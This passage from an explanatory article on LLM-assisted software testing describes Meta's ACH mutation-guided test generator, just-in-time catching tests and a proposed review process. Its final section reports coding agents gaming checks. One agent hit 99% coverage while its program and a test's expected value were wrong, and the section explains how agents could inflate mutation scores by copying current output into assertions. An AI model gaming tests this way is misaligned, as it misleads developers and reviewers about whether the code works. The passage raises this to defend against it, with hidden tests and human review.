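
One mistake gets through all six steps. If Ada enters her current address again, the function rejects it as a duplicate, although the ticket excludes only addresses that belong to *another* account. Coverage and mutants don't reveal missing code, so a reviewer has to think of this case while reading the ticket.

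### Meta's tests written from mutants

At Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, a language model does much of the work in step 6. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH, which writes mutants and then tests that kill them:

1. An engineer describes a concern, for example with a past bug that showed a message to the wrong people.
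2. The model writes a similar bug into a copy of existing code.
3. The system keeps the mutant only if it compiles and all existing tests still pass.
4. The model judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original. If not, the system discards it.
5. The model writes a test. The system runs it to confirm that it passes reliably on the original and fails on the mutant.
6. An engineer reviews the test like any other code change, with the mutant as an example of what it catches.

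Comments complicated the fourth step. In a manual check, about a quarter of the mutants contained nothing new except a comment, and some of these comments described a bug that didn't exist. The comments misled the model that compared the versions. After comments and identical copies were removed automatically, 95% of the mutants that the system rejected as equivalent really were, and it found 96% of all equivalent mutants.

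In late 2024, Meta applied ACH, its test-generation tool, to 10,795 classes in its Android apps and related products, and the tool produced 571 tests. Nearly half (277) added no line coverage, so a rule that accepts only tests with new coverage would have rejected them.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, or 73%. They accepted 90 of 100 at Messenger but only 50 of 91 at WhatsApp, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect different team habits. Engineers considered 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, which ACH was meant to address, but accepted many of the others because they covered new code or a difficult special case. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how many real bugs the tests later caught. Meta said in *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) that it was extending ACH to more programming languages and other concerns.

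ACH's tests must pass on the current code, so they guard only against future bugs. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls these "hardening" tests and proposes a second kind, "catching" tests, which should fail on a faulty change before anyone merges it.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests for risky code changes. A model infers what the programmer intended from the change's code, title and summary, and lists what could go wrong. It then creates mutants, which are copies of the old version with those faults added, and writes tests that pass on the old version but fail on the mutants. The system runs these tests on the proposed change. A failure means that some behaviour has changed, perhaps on purpose, so automatic filters remove likely false alarms before anyone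 asks the engineer about it.

Over about six weeks in autumn 2025, the team asked engineers about 41 such failures. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. The engineers dismissed each of the other 33 in only a few minutes. Becker and colleagues don't report how many bugs the system missed.

These tests never enter the code base, so nobody has to decide whether to accept them. According to Meta (2026), nobody has to review or maintain them either, and an engineer gets involved only when one catches something. They don't replace a permanent suite. They also wouldn't have caught the bug in `change_email()`, because the function is new and a test of it can't pass on the old version of the code.

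### When the checks become targets

An agent can optimize for any fixed check. In the experiment from *TDD inside the agent loop*, the instructions for every run required at least 80% coverage. One solution reached 99%, but its program added an employee count to a dollar total, and one of its tests used the wrong total as its expected value.

A high mutation score is harder to reach, but an agent can raise the score by copying the program's current output into hundreds of assertions. Nearly every mutant then changes some output and makes a test fail. The tests would also treat the output of existing bugs as correct, so they could fail when someone fixes a bug.

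The fourth step is the best defence against this, because the ticket exists independently of the code. A team can also keep a few acceptance tests where the agent can't read them, as Luu did, and have CI select the mutants after the agent has finished. Hidden tests lose their value if the agent can keep trying until they pass, so a person should look at the change after a second or third failure.

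Some engineers would rely less on people. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports seeing a workflow with heavy testing and no code review produce much higher quality than any workflow based on review. Luu gives no figures, and learned testing at a company whose methods happen to suit AI agents well. A team without that experience could still automate steps 1, 5 and 6 for every change and have its reviewers concentrate on the mocks and expected values, because checking those requires knowing what the program is supposed to do.
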